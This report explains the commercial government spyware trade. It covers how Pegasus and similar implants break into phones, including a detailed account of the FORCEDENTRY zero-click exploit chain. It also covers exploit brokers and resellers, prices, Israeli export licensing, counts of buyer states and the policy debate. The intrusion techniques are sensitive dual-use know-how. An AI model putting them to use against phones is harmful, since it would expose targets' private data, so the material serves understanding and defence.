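# Commercial spyware sold to governments, and what its misuse implies for AI-enabled hacking

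## How government spyware breaks into a phone

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell, mainly to governments, and that secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group first developed in 2011 and which runs on iPhones and Android phones. *Buying Spying* (2024), by Google's Threat Analysis Group, reports that the group was tracking about 40 companies that build or sell spyware, including NSO.

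NSO has advertised Pegasus as a tool for investigating terrorism and crime that "leaves no traces whatsoever". Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) presents evidence against both claims, documenting traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and human rights defenders. Much of what is publicly known about how the software works comes from similar investigations. People who suspect an attack give their phones to forensic researchers, who search them for traces and have a few times found the attack code itself. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has made several of the most important discoveries.

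### Flaws, exploits and chains

Phone software contains mistakes, and a mistake that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability. An exploit is code, or a method, that uses a vulnerability to make the device do what the attacker wants. Once a manufacturer learns of a vulnerability, it can write a fix, or patch, and release it in an update. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the manufacturer has released a patch, so installing updates promptly doesn't protect against it.

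One exploit is seldom enough to take over a modern phone. The operating system confines each app to a sandbox, which stops it from reaching other apps' data unless the user gives permission. Spyware that asked for permission would give itself away, so vendors build an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that each defeat one layer of the phone's protection. A typical chain begins with remote code execution, which lets the attacker run instructions on the phone from a distance. A sandbox escape then gives the attacker access beyond the app that was attacked. Finally, local privilege escalation gives the attacker "root" privilege, the highest level of control over the device. With root, the attacker can install an implant, the program that collects data from the phone and sends it out.

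Root privilege also lets an implant read encrypted messages. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so that nobody in between can read it. But the message is readable on both phones, and an implant with root privilege can copy it from either one without breaking the encryption. A careful person's messages are therefore exposed if the other person's phone is hacked. Google's Threat Analysis Group points out that the attacker does not need a separate exploit for each app, because root privilege gives access to the data of all of them. Epeius, an Android implant from the Italian vendor Cy4Gate, has one component that copies the databases of Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram, another that records internet calls and another that takes screenshots.

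### The stages of an infection

An attack starts when a government customer chooses a person and finds an address for that person's phone. For NSO's Pegasus, a phone number can be enough. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on its users, and CyberScoop, a security news site, quoted a filing in which WhatsApp's lawyers described the customer's part as entering the number and pressing "Install". According to the same filing, which The Record also reported, NSO controls every aspect of delivering the spyware and retrieving the data. This is one side's argument, though it draws on testimony by NSO's executives. NSO has long maintained that it does not know whom its clients target. Google's analysts give customers a larger role across the industry as a whole, saying that the customer picks the target, writes the lure and directs the implant.

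Next the attacker has to get the exploit onto the phone. The simplest way is to text the victim a link. This is a one-click attack, which works only if the victim taps the link, so vendors have put effort into getting victims to tap. Google's analysts believe that attackers using software from the Italian vendor RCS Lab in a 2021 campaign asked the target's mobile operator to cut the target's data connection. The attackers then posed as the operator and texted the target a link to spyware disguised as an app that would restore the connection.

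Network injection redirects a phone's ordinary web browsing to a server that delivers spyware, so the attacker doesn't have to trick the target into opening a malicious link. In July 2019, a Moroccan activist typed the address of Yahoo's French site into his phone, and within a few milliseconds the attack redirected his browser to a server that delivered Pegasus. Amnesty International concluded that such redirections came either from a fake mobile phone mast near the target or from equipment inside the mobile operator's network.

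A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim. The exploit arrives in a message or call that the phone processes automatically, so even a cautious person has nothing suspicious to avoid. Amnesty's researchers found zero-click Pegasus attacks from May 2018 onwards, including one in July 2021 that succeeded against a fully updated iPhone 12.

When the malicious page or message reaches the phone, it triggers a flaw in the program that opens it, which lets the attacker run code inside that program. The attacker then uses more flaws to break out of that program and into the operating system. In December 2022, Google found an attack on Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates, built with tools from the Spanish vendor Variston, that used six flaws to get from the web browser to the core of the operating system. It then sent the browser to a popular, harmless website, so the owner saw only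 an ordinary page. A fake app takes fewer steps, because a victim who installs it has already let the attacker's code run.

Installation can take seconds. Amnesty's researchers reconstructed a February 2019 installation on a Moroccan journalist's iPhone. About ten seconds after the browser's first recorded contact with the Pegasus server, a component of the spyware was running with root privilege. By then the attackers had also changed a setting, probably to stop the phone from sending crash reports that might have alerted Apple's engineers. Another component started less than a minute later.

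Once installed, Pegasus can take text messages, emails, contacts, call logs, photographs, passwords and browsing history, follow the phone's location, gather data from messaging apps, and switch on the microphone and camera. The microphone and camera can also record people nearby who have never been targets. The operator sends commands to the implant through a command-and-control server, and the stolen data returns by a similar route. Operators can limit what they collect. Epeius came with 18 separate components, and a customer could set it, for instance, to record only when the target called a particular number.

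Spyware starts removing its traces during the attack and continues for as long as the implant is in place. Spyware that stays on a phone is easier to find, so many customers of the vendor Intellexa decline to pay extra for an implant that survives a restart and plan to infect the phone again when they need to. Pegasus erases records of its own activity, but on some iPhones it deleted one set of entries and left others that referred to them. Citizen Lab had seen this pattern only with Pegasus, so the incomplete deletion became a way to identify it.

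### FORCEDENTRY, 2021

The attack that outsiders have studied in most detail is FORCEDENTRY, which Citizen Lab named. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) describe in *FORCEDENTRY* how they found it. In March 2021 they examined a Saudi activist's iPhone, established that someone had hacked it with Pegasus, and obtained a backup. When they later re-examined the backup, they noticed files that had arrived by iMessage, Apple's messaging service, immediately before the hack. All had names ending in ".gif", the label for the small looping animations people send in chats, but none was a GIF. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny file that crashed the program handling it, and four were PDFs.

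The researchers sent the files to Apple on 7 September 2021. Six days later Apple confirmed that they contained a zero-day and released a fix for iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches. Marczak and colleagues believed the exploit had been in use since at least February. They attributed it to NSO with high confidence, partly because of the faulty deletion and partly because the spyware used an internal name they knew from a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. They had never published that name, so an imitator was unlikely to have copied it.

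A picture can take over a phone because the phone has to run a good deal of code on data from a stranger before it can show the picture. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, traced how this worked in iMessage. Apple wanted GIFs to loop endlessly, so iMessage processed every incoming file with a .gif ending before displaying the message. The software that did this identified each file's real format from its contents, not its name, and passed the file to the matching decoder. It could handle more than 20 formats, some of them obscure. It also ran outside BlastDoor, a tightly restricted compartment that Apple had recently added to iMessage to contain malicious messages. Anyone who knew a person's phone number could therefore reach a large body of old code on that person's phone.

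NSO chose a decoder for a compression method from the late 1990s that was designed for office scanners and can be used inside PDF files. The method makes scanned pages small by storing one copy of each letter shape and redrawing it wherever it recurs. The decoder's flaw was an integer overflow, which Google's Threat Analysis Group explains with a two-digit counter that shows 00 when 1 is added to 99. A count of image parts wrapped round to a small number in the same way, so the decoder set aside too little memory and the data spilled into the memory next to it. NSO arranged the spill so that the decoder no longer stopped at the edge of the page. Instructions to draw on the page could then alter memory far outside the picture.

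Up to this point the attack resembled many others. The attacker then has to calculate where things are in the phone's memory, and in a web browser the browser's own scripting language can do the calculating. The image format has no scripting language, but it does have commands for correcting letter shapes. These combine black and white dots according to simple logical rules, such as making a dot black only if two others are both black. A processor's circuits follow the same rules, and enough of them together can carry out any computation. NSO's engineers combined more than 70,000 drawing commands into a small computer, with its own storage and arithmetic, that existed only while the phone was decoding one image. They then wrote the next step of the attack as a program for that computer.

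Beer and Groß, who find and analyse exploits professionally, called this "pretty incredible, and at the same time, pretty terrifying". Judging from a single captured attack, they ranked FORCEDENTRY among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and wrote that NSO's capabilities rivalled those previously thought to belong to only a handful of states. The customer who used the exploit didn't need the skill to build it.

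Beer and Groß (2022) showed in a second analysis that the sandbox escape combined legitimate features of Apple's software in an order nobody had intended. It corrupted no memory, so the most advanced protections then available or planned, which look for corrupted memory, had no effect on it. At this stage the attack also deleted the file that had carried it, so that the victim would see no message. It then reported the phone's model and software version to a server, fetched further instructions and ran them. No outside researcher has recovered those instructions, but Google's analysts infer that the attack needed at least one more exploit, to gain root access, before it could install Pegasus. Apple later moved GIF processing inside BlastDoor and cut back the feature that had made the escape possible.

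Beer and Groß wrote that only giving up the device could prevent a zero-click attack, which left people in the activist's position with little practical defense. That is less true now that Apple offers an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts what a phone will process.

### Why vendors keep needing new exploits

A patch goes to every phone of the same kind, so one discovery can make an exploit useless to all of a vendor's customers at once. NSO has repeatedly lost exploits and replaced them. WhatsApp disabled one called Heaven in 2018. Another, Eden, was used in attacks on about 1,400 WhatsApp users, which WhatsApp stopped in May 2019. In 2020 NSO had a zero-click exploit for iMessage, which BlastDoor probably closed off, and Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response. Two years after Apple fixed FORCEDENTRY, Citizen Lab found another iMessage zero-click exploit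 delivering Pegasus to the phone of an employee of a Washington organisation, as described in *BLASTPASS* (2023). *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) recounts that it worked against the latest iPhone software until Apple issued an emergency update fixing two vulnerabilities. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025), WhatsApp and Meta complained that NSO had repeatedly worked around security updates and had continued to attack WhatsApp's servers after the lawsuit began.

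Customers pay for access that lasts. A leaked Intellexa offer promised a year of maintenance, during which the company would replace any zero-day in its chain that a manufacturer patched. On 14 April 2023, Google patched two vulnerabilities that Intellexa was using against the Chrome browser. Activity by Intellexa's customers dropped for more than 40 days, until the company introduced a new exploit. Google spotted it quickly and patched Chrome within four days, so roughly 45 days of work gave customers less than a week of use. This example covers only one vendor and one browser, and Google can time only the exploits it detects.

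Patches also protect only the phones that have received them. Two of the six vulnerabilities in the Samsung attack already had fixes. One fix was almost a year old, but Samsung had not yet added it to its phones. The other was missing from Samsung's browser, which ran on an older version of Chrome's code.

Better defences have made phones harder to break into but haven't stopped the spyware trade. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, not including any that went undetected. For the first time in Google's records, analysts attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to governments' own espionage groups. Zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in a year, partly because several break-ins now required chains of three or more vulnerabilities, and partly because researchers happened to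 capture more complete chains.

### What AI-enabled hacking means

AI-enabled hacking is the use of AI for any part of this work: finding flaws, writing exploits, running intrusions, or sorting stolen data that someone would otherwise have to read and listen to. Charrier and colleagues expected that in 2026 attackers would use AI to scout targets and to find and exploit flaws faster, and that defenders would use it to find and patch the same flaws first. Three kinds of system matter here. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model set up to do a multi-step task with tools and little supervision, such as carrying an intrusion from one stage to the next. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it.

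## How hacking tools reach government buyers

Several businesses usually stand between the person who finds a flaw in a phone and the official who exploits it to read someone's messages. Each takes a share of the money and sees only part of the trade. The exporting country's government often has to approve the sale, and it may want something from the buyer in return.

### From a flaw to a product

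The supply chain begins with researchers who look for vulnerabilities. Some work for spyware vendors, while others work alone or in small firms and can sell their discoveries from anywhere. TechCrunch reported in April 2024 that the company Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones, and up to $5 million for Android phones. Those were advertised prices for the best finds, and outsiders don't know how often Crowdfense pays them.

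Crowdfense is an exploit broker, a dealer that buys exploits from researchers and sells them to vendors or governments. Brokers rarely talk on the record. *Mythical Beasts*, a brief on middlemen from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on anonymous interviews with brokers, hackers and company executives in late 2025. Several interviewees said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent to the price. At that rate, the final buyer of an exploit that passes through three brokers pays a third to a half more than the researcher received. These figures are anecdotal, but no better ones are public.

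Brokers earn that margin through their contacts. A researcher with a flaw to sell seldom knows which vendor needs it, and may never learn which government uses it. Secrecy also lets a broker sell the same exploit to several vendors. Interviewees considered this disreputable, and it is risky for the vendors, because one vendor's careless customer can expose the exploit for all of them.

The vendor turns exploits into a product that a police officer can operate. It joins them into a chain, adds the implant and the servers that control it, and replaces parts that stop working. It knows which government signed the contract, unless the sale went through a reseller. WhatsApp and NSO disagreed in court about how much the vendor knows about the targets. The question came up again on 3 December 2026, when Polish prosecutors charged nine people in an inquiry into surveillance. Tusk alleged that NSO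 had access to the Pegasus data (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). If he is right, a foreign company could see what Polish agencies were collecting. NSO has long denied having such access.

### Resellers, holding companies and investors

Many vendors sell through resellers, which obtain the rights to a finished product and sell it on, often rebranded or bundled with training and support. MATIC, the reseller that supplied Pegasus to Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau, added nearly $1.5 million to the price. Some resellers also help run the product. Resellers working with Intellexa, the vendor of Predator spyware, have set up training centres and supplied systems for analysing data.

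Resellers can reach customers that a vendor cannot, or would rather not, deal with openly. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. The Atlantic Council thinks this purchase would probably not have happened without middlemen. In 2021, Passitora, a company in Intellexa's group, sold surveillance technology to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands, and Toru supplied it to Bangladesh.

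*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an earlier report in the same series, identified ten companies that had resold or brokered spyware in Mexico, some of them active since at least 2011. Documents released by later Mexican administrations show that these companies sold Pegasus to state agencies under contracts that obscured what the agencies were buying and that NSO had made it, so an auditor reading such a contract would not have known that the agency had bought spyware.

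Holding companies make it hard to tell who owns a spyware vendor. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a web of holding companies and vendors. The Israeli vendor Candiru used at least five company names between 2014 and 2020, according to Citizen Lab. Where a vendor is based also matters, because export rules differ between countries and some governments enforce them loosely. NSO set up subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus to help sell its products, and Intellexa established itself in Cyprus, Greece and Malta, according to Feldstein and Kot's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023).

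Investors fund spyware companies and hope to sell them for more than they paid. The American private equity firm Francisco Partners bought control of NSO in 2014 for about $120 million, and a buyout five years later valued it at about $1 billion. Graham and colleagues counted 31 US investors in their 2025 data, up from 11 in the first edition, which made the United States the largest source of investors in their sample. One of them, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in early 2025, although the US government had blacklisted Candiru in 2021.

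A long supply chain makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Intelligence analysts normally assess a threat by asking what someone intends to do and whether they can do it. Annabel W writes in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) struggled to judge intent in this trade. The developer, seller and investor can all be at least one step removed from the attack, and the same product can serve a lawful investigation or an unlawful one.

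### From Hacking Team to Paragon

European companies dominated the early trade. FinFisher was based in Germany and Hacking Team in Italy, and researchers linked both companies' products to abuses in several countries. Hacking Team also sold through other firms, including the Italian company RCS Lab, which helped it sell to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan from as early as 2012. RCS Lab later became a spyware vendor itself.

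In July 2015 a hacker broke into the spyware vendor Hacking Team and published about 400 gigabytes of its files. The leak gave outsiders an unusually full view of its business, including executives' emails, customer invoices and source code. Hacking Team's products were then in use in 41 countries. The company had promised not to supply governments that would use its software to abuse human rights, but the files showed a 2012 invoice for €480,000 to Sudan's intelligence service and a $1 million sale to Ethiopia. Attackers soon reused exploits from the leak.

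Hacking Team never fully recovered. It changed owners, took the name Memento Labs and has won few new clients. FinFisher became insolvent after German authorities raided it, and had closed by March 2022. Feldstein and Kot found that governments responded by switching to newer companies such as NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, which makes Predator. Their data depends on what journalists happened to discover. Hacking Team appears often in it partly because its files leaked, so less exposed competitors may have sold more than the record shows.

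NSO was founded in Israel in 2010. The following year Mexico, which wanted help against drug cartels, became the first country to buy NSO's Pegasus spyware. Mexico paid NSO more than $15 million for three projects over three years, according to company emails from 2013 that The New York Times obtained. Other Israeli founders soon entered the market. Candiru started in 2014 and at first focused on computers. Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, founded Intellexa in the late 2010s. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives linked to the company (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*).

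Paragon, the newest of the four Israeli-founded companies, presents itself as the respectable choice. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak helped found it in 2019, and a former commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, led it. Verdict, a business news site, reports that Paragon advertises "ethically based tools, teams, and insights" and counts law enforcement and intelligence agencies in Israel, Europe and the United States among its clients. Its main product is spyware called Graphite.

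The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon in late 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, a US company that sells to military and law enforcement agencies. Verdict put the price at more than $500 million, while Globes' *Cyberattack co Paragon agrees SPAC merger at $1.25b valuation* (2026) gives $900 million. The higher figure probably includes payments that depended on later growth. The combined business plans to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, reports that it had revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29 percent more than the year before. Paragon accounts for 85 percent of that revenue, or about $227 million, according to Gilead (2026) in the Hebrew edition of Globes.

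Feldstein and Kot cite an estimate of more than $12 billion for global spyware sales. If one of the best-known vendors earns less than $250 million a year, that estimate probably covers much more than the phone spyware described here.

### What governments pay

Vendors don't publish price lists, so the known prices come mainly from leaks and court cases. In 2016, The New York Times published figures from an NSO proposal, and an NSO executive testified about later prices at the 2025 trial in WhatsApp's case. Citizen Lab described a leaked Candiru offer, and Google's Threat Analysis Group described one from Intellexa.

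| Date | Seller | Price | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hacking Team | $1 million | Sale to Ethiopia |
| 2016 | NSO | $500,000 for installation plus $650,000 | Ten iPhones or ten Android phones |
| 2018–2020 | NSO | $7 million | Up to 15 phones at a time, for European customers |
| By 2020 | Candiru | €16 million | Unlimited attempts, but only ten devices at a time |
| 2022 | Intellexa | €8 million | Ten phones at a time, using one-click attacks |

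Vendors generally charge by the number of devices a customer can monitor at once. A customer licensed for ten devices can stop watching one person and start on another, so even a small licence can be used against many people over a year. Vendors often charge more for foreign targets. Intellexa's basic price covered only phones with domestic numbers, and NSO charged European customers another $1 million to $2 million to spy abroad.

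Governments also keep paying after installation. NSO's 2016 proposal included an annual maintenance fee of 17 percent of the total price. Vendors train the customer's staff, help with problems and update the software. If a government stops paying, it loses those updates, and the software will soon fail against newer phones.

NSO's price per phone seems to have risen from $115,000 in the 2016 proposal to about $467,000 between 2018 and 2020. Better phone security may explain some of the increase, but the two packages may have differed in other ways, and the 2016 figure is an asking price that may not be what a customer paid.

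Price doesn't seem to be a major barrier to buying spyware, since dozens of governments have bought it and most national security services can afford a few million dollars. The Atlantic Council's interviewees believed that middlemen's markups made the best tools too expensive for smaller states, which may be true of the most expensive products.

### Why governments buy instead of build

Most governments could not easily build a comparable tool. They would need engineers who can find flaws in the latest phones, turn them into reliable exploits and replace those exploits when manufacturers patch the flaws. An NCSC assessment in 2023 called the commercial market "almost certainly transformational" for dozens of states without these skills, because it gave them capabilities that would otherwise take decades to develop. *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee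 on Intelligence* describes such governments as a "pay-to-play" tier, with plenty of money but too few trained engineers.

The expertise often comes from other governments. Scott-Railton told the committee that many spyware developers are veterans of intelligence services allied with the United States. Governments spend years training these people, and when they leave for private companies, foreign states can buy the results.

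Governments also buy spyware for reasons other than a lack of skill. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reports that 14 of the European Union's 27 member states had bought from NSO, and Paragon has customers in Israel and the United States, whose own agencies are among the most capable. A police force may have no access to its country's intelligence tools, and a commercial product is ready to use.

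Governments and hacking groups with little money can turn to cheaper suppliers. Feldstein and Kot describe small firms and hackers for hire who adapt freely available code. An Italian company, GR Sistemi, built its spyware by repackaging an open-source program for controlling Android phones remotely. A hacking group in Pakistan downloaded a free tool and made minor changes to it. Such attacks usually depend on tricking the victim into installing something, and they are less effective than zero-click exploits, which require no action from the victim. But they cost little to repeat, and when many groups use the same code, investigators find it harder to work out who was responsible.

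### Israel's export licences

Feldstein and Kot found that 56 of the 74 governments in their data had bought spyware or phone-extraction tools from companies based in or connected to Israel. Israel's export rules therefore affect much of the world's supply of these tools.

Israel regulates spyware much as it regulates weapons. Under a 2007 law, a vendor needs the defence ministry's permission to market a controlled product to a foreign customer, and separate permission to export it. Buyers have to sign a declaration about how they will use the software, and since December 2021 the standard declaration has limited them to fighting terrorism and serious crime. In November 2021, weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37.

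The ministry therefore knows the official buyer of every product it licenses, which is more than most participants in the trade know. Israel says it has no access to the information customers collect. A licence determines who may buy the software, but after that the ministry relies largely on the customer's promises and the vendor's reports.

Licensing also gives Israel something to offer other governments. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, calls it "spyware diplomacy" when a government lets domestic companies sell spyware abroad to win diplomatic favour. In January 2022, Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times Magazine that Israel had approved Pegasus sales to countries whose support it wanted, including Poland, Hungary and India. They also noted that Mexico and Panama had moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after buying Pegasus.

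The voting pattern is weak evidence on its own, because a government becoming friendlier to Israel might both buy Israeli products and vote with Israel. The reporters' account of Saudi Arabia is more direct evidence. In 2020, they wrote, Israel's defence ministry declined to renew the kingdom's Pegasus licence because of abuses. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister at the time, whose office told the ministry to fix the problem. A spokesman denied that Netanyahu had offered such systems to foreign leaders in exchange for political gains.

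Israel has also withheld licences for diplomatic reasons unrelated to how a government treats its own citizens. Bergman and Mazzetti reported in March 2022 that Israel, fearing it would anger Russia, had refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus and had stopped Estonia from using it against Russian phones.

Vendors can also arrange their business so that Israeli licensing doesn't apply. The Israeli vendor Quadream set up a reseller called InReach in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and avoid export controls. Intellexa's Israeli founder ran the company from Europe, where each EU member state issues its own export licences, so a company refused in one country can look for a more willing government in another.

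### Counting buyers and sellers

Nobody outside the trade has a full list of its customers. The Carnegie Endowment's count is the easiest to check because its researchers published their data, which came from public reports. They found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023, and they classified 44 of them as autocracies and 30 as democracies.

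Digital forensics tools extract data from a phone that the police physically hold, so the figure is not a count of governments that can hack phones remotely. The December 2020 version of the inventory listed 65 governments. The researchers reorganised the data before publishing the new total, and wider press coverage after the Pegasus scandal helped them find more cases, so the increase of nine partly reflects better information.

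In April 2023 the NCSC gave a higher estimate, that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. The agency used classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so it may have counted secret purchases that Carnegie could not see. But it didn't publish a list of countries, so outsiders can't check the total.

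In April 2026 the NCSC raised its estimate of how many countries have access to commercial spyware to about 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The earlier British estimate of 80 was made three years before, but SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments* dates it to 2025, which makes the growth look much faster than it was.

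Michael Casey, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, had already given a similar number in January 2025, when he said that "nearly 100" countries had bought phone spyware (Breaking Defense, *Nearly 100 countries have acquired cellphone spyware ‘and they’re using it’*, 2025). In date order, the official figures rise rapidly until January 2025 and hardly at all afterwards, but the apparent slowdown may only reflect differences between the two agencies' information and definitions.

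The Carnegie total and the NCSC's 2023 estimate are also cumulative. A government that bought Hacking Team's software in 2012 and nothing since still counts as a buyer, so the totals don't fall when customers stop using spyware. Together, the counts make it very likely that commercial spyware has reached at least 80 countries, and probably about 100. They can't show how many governments use it today or how fast that number is growing.

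The Atlantic Council instead counts participants in the market. Its first map, published in 2024, covered 435 entities in 42 countries. These countries are where vendors, suppliers, investors and their associates are based, so the number of countries can't be compared with the counts of buyers. The map listed only 49 vendors, most of which came to light through company registers, court records, news reports or leaks.

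The 2025 update expanded the map to 561 entities in 46 countries. Of the 130 additions, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only four were vendors. Graham and colleagues classed 43 of the additions as established in 2024, so most of the others had existed earlier but the first edition had missed them. The researchers conclude that the market is growing, and the new investment supports this, but the count rose from 435 to 561 mostly because they found more entities that already existed. Company registers in Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates reveal little or nothing, so the map probably still misses many participants.

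### Who used the zero-days of 2025

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and its analysts could link 42 of them to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. They linked 18 to spyware vendors and their customers (15 firmly and three as likely), 15 to state espionage groups (12 firmly and three as likely), and the remaining nine to criminals seeking money.

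The vendors' lead of three is small when more than half of the vulnerabilities have no known user. Google's method may also favour the vendors, because it counts individual vulnerabilities and a single exploit chain can add several to their total. State groups concentrated on the routers, firewalls and security products that protect organisations' networks. Charrier and colleagues warn that attacks on equipment at the edge of a network are hard to detect, which could lead them to undercount the states' share.

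The figures still suggest that governments without their own experts now get advanced exploits from vendors. A Google engineer told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks sell mainly to nation states, so governments were probably behind most of the vendor attacks too. State groups linked to China used at least ten of the 15 zero-days attributed to state groups. All other governments' own hackers together used at most five that Google could identify, compared with 18 for the vendors and their customers.

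## Three views on selling spyware to governments

Most people in this debate accept that police sometimes need to read a suspect's messages, and that governments have used spyware against journalists and political opponents. They disagree about whether sales to governments should continue, and under what rules. Vendors and many of their customers think it is legitimate to sell spyware to vetted government agencies under an export licence. The governments behind the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by Britain and France, want the trade to continue under stricter rules. Human rights groups and UN experts want sales to stop, at least until working safeguards exist.

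### The case for licensed sales

Police have long tapped phone calls with a court's permission and the phone company's help. End-to-end encryption defeats this method because the company carrying a message can't read it. The FBI calls the problem "going dark". NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* quotes a former FBI director describing officials who have legal authority to intercept a message but "lack the technical ability to do so".

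European police make the same complaint. An EU expert group called end-to-end encryption "the biggest technical challenge" for investigators, according to TechRadar's *VPN services may soon become a new target of EU lawmakers*. EU ministers endorsed the group's recommendations and asked the European Commission for a plan to act on them. The *Concluding report of the High-Level Group on access to data* (2024) covers commercial tools that police use for judicial purposes, but leaves national security to each member state.

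A backdoor, a deliberate weakness in every phone or app, could restore access for authorities with a warrant. NSO presents Pegasus as less intrusive, similar to a traditional wiretap, because it targets one suspect at a time and leaves everyone else's encryption intact.

The most careful version of this argument comes from security researchers who did not sell spyware. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues opposed an FBI proposal to make internet companies build wiretapping into their services. US law already required such a feature in telephone exchanges, and in Greece someone had used a similar one to listen to the prime minister's calls. The researchers expected criminals and foreign spies to exploit any new feature. They argued that police with a court order should instead use the many flaws that phones and computers already contain.

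Bellovin and colleagues would require police to report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they discovered it. They thought patches reached users slowly enough that police would still have a useful set of exploits. The spyware trade doesn't meet this condition, because vendors depend on keeping the flaws they exploit secret. The researchers also limited their argument to intercepting communications and excluded searches of stored files, whereas Pegasus does both. Their paper therefore supports police hacking in principle, but gives much less support to the spyware trade as it exists.

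Vendors try to prevent abuse by choosing which governments to sell to. NSO Group gives each country a score from 1 to 100, based on nine published indices covering areas such as press freedom and corruption. It won't sell to a country that scores below 25, and it keeps a list of 58 countries it won't do business with. At the end of 2023 it had 56 customers in 31 countries. It reported that since 2021 it had rejected, on human rights grounds, about 10 percent of potential new sales and about 35 percent of the value of proposed deals. It had also suspended or cut off six customers, losing $57 million in revenue. NSO can also shut down a customer's system remotely.

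Paragon says it sells only to "a select group of global democracies", mainly the United States and its allies, and ends the contract of any customer that illicitly targets journalists (Apostol, 2025, *Paragon Spyware Maker Confirms Selling to the US Government and Allied Nations*). Paragon told Il Sole 24 Ore that it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used its system illegally against a journalist, and had ended its Italian contracts when they declined. The Italian minister Luca Ciriani had earlier denied that Paragon had dropped Italy. He told parliament that the country's services used such tools lawfully against terrorists and criminals, "like all intelligence agencies in the world" (ANSA, 2025).

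Vendors find it hard to prove the benefits. NSO Group quotes an unnamed Western European customer who used Pegasus to get into kidnappers' phones and choose the moment for a rescue. The company argues that secrecy hides successes like this while abuses become public. That is probably true, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the successes or comparing them with the harm.

NSO made a similar argument in court in November 2025, after a judge banned it from targeting WhatsApp. It asked the court to pause the ban while it appealed, arguing that the ban would stop it from supplying "authorized government investigations", could put it out of business and would deprive the FBI of a tool it might want later (CyberScoop, *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*).

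### The case for rules

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, and participating states agreed a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware* (Korzak, 2026) describes the code as accepting that governments may use hacking tools for "lawful purposes", such as national security and investigating serious crime. The code's supporters try to separate "responsible" from "irresponsible" use and expect governments to control their own buying and hacking as well as the companies they license.

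Microsoft and Meta, whose products spyware vendors attack, have also recommended more transparency and stricter limits on which spyware governments may buy and how they may use it.

Supporters of rules argue that a complete halt would take away the only tools poorer states can get, while states that can build their own would keep them. Korzak warns that this sets "have" states against "have not" states, which makes a strict international agreement harder to reach.

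NSO also wants international rules. It argues that differing national laws reward countries that regulate weakly, because the industry can move there. In January 2026 it cited its submission to a Pall Mall consultation as a sign of its commitment to responsible governance. A British official replied that taking part in a consultation did not make a company a "responsible actor", according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

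Korzak considers the code's idea of responsibility poorly defined. Human rights law has more precise tests. Feldstein and Kot argue that governments should use spyware only as a last resort, against specific people suspected of serious crimes or grave threats to national security, and should collect only relevant data. Each use should satisfy the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality.

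### The legal tests applied to one warrant

Suppose detectives in a European country suspect a man of smuggling guns. An informant has told them the man arranges deliveries through an encrypted messaging app, and a tap on his phone line has produced nothing useful. They ask a judge for a warrant to put spyware on his phone for 30 days.

Legality means a law must authorise what the police want to do. The judge would look for a statute that lets police hack phones in such cases, with rules on who approves the hacking and how long it may last. An old law on tapping phone lines might not be enough, because spyware can reach everything on the phone. If no suitable law exists, the judge should refuse the request, no matter how strong the evidence is.

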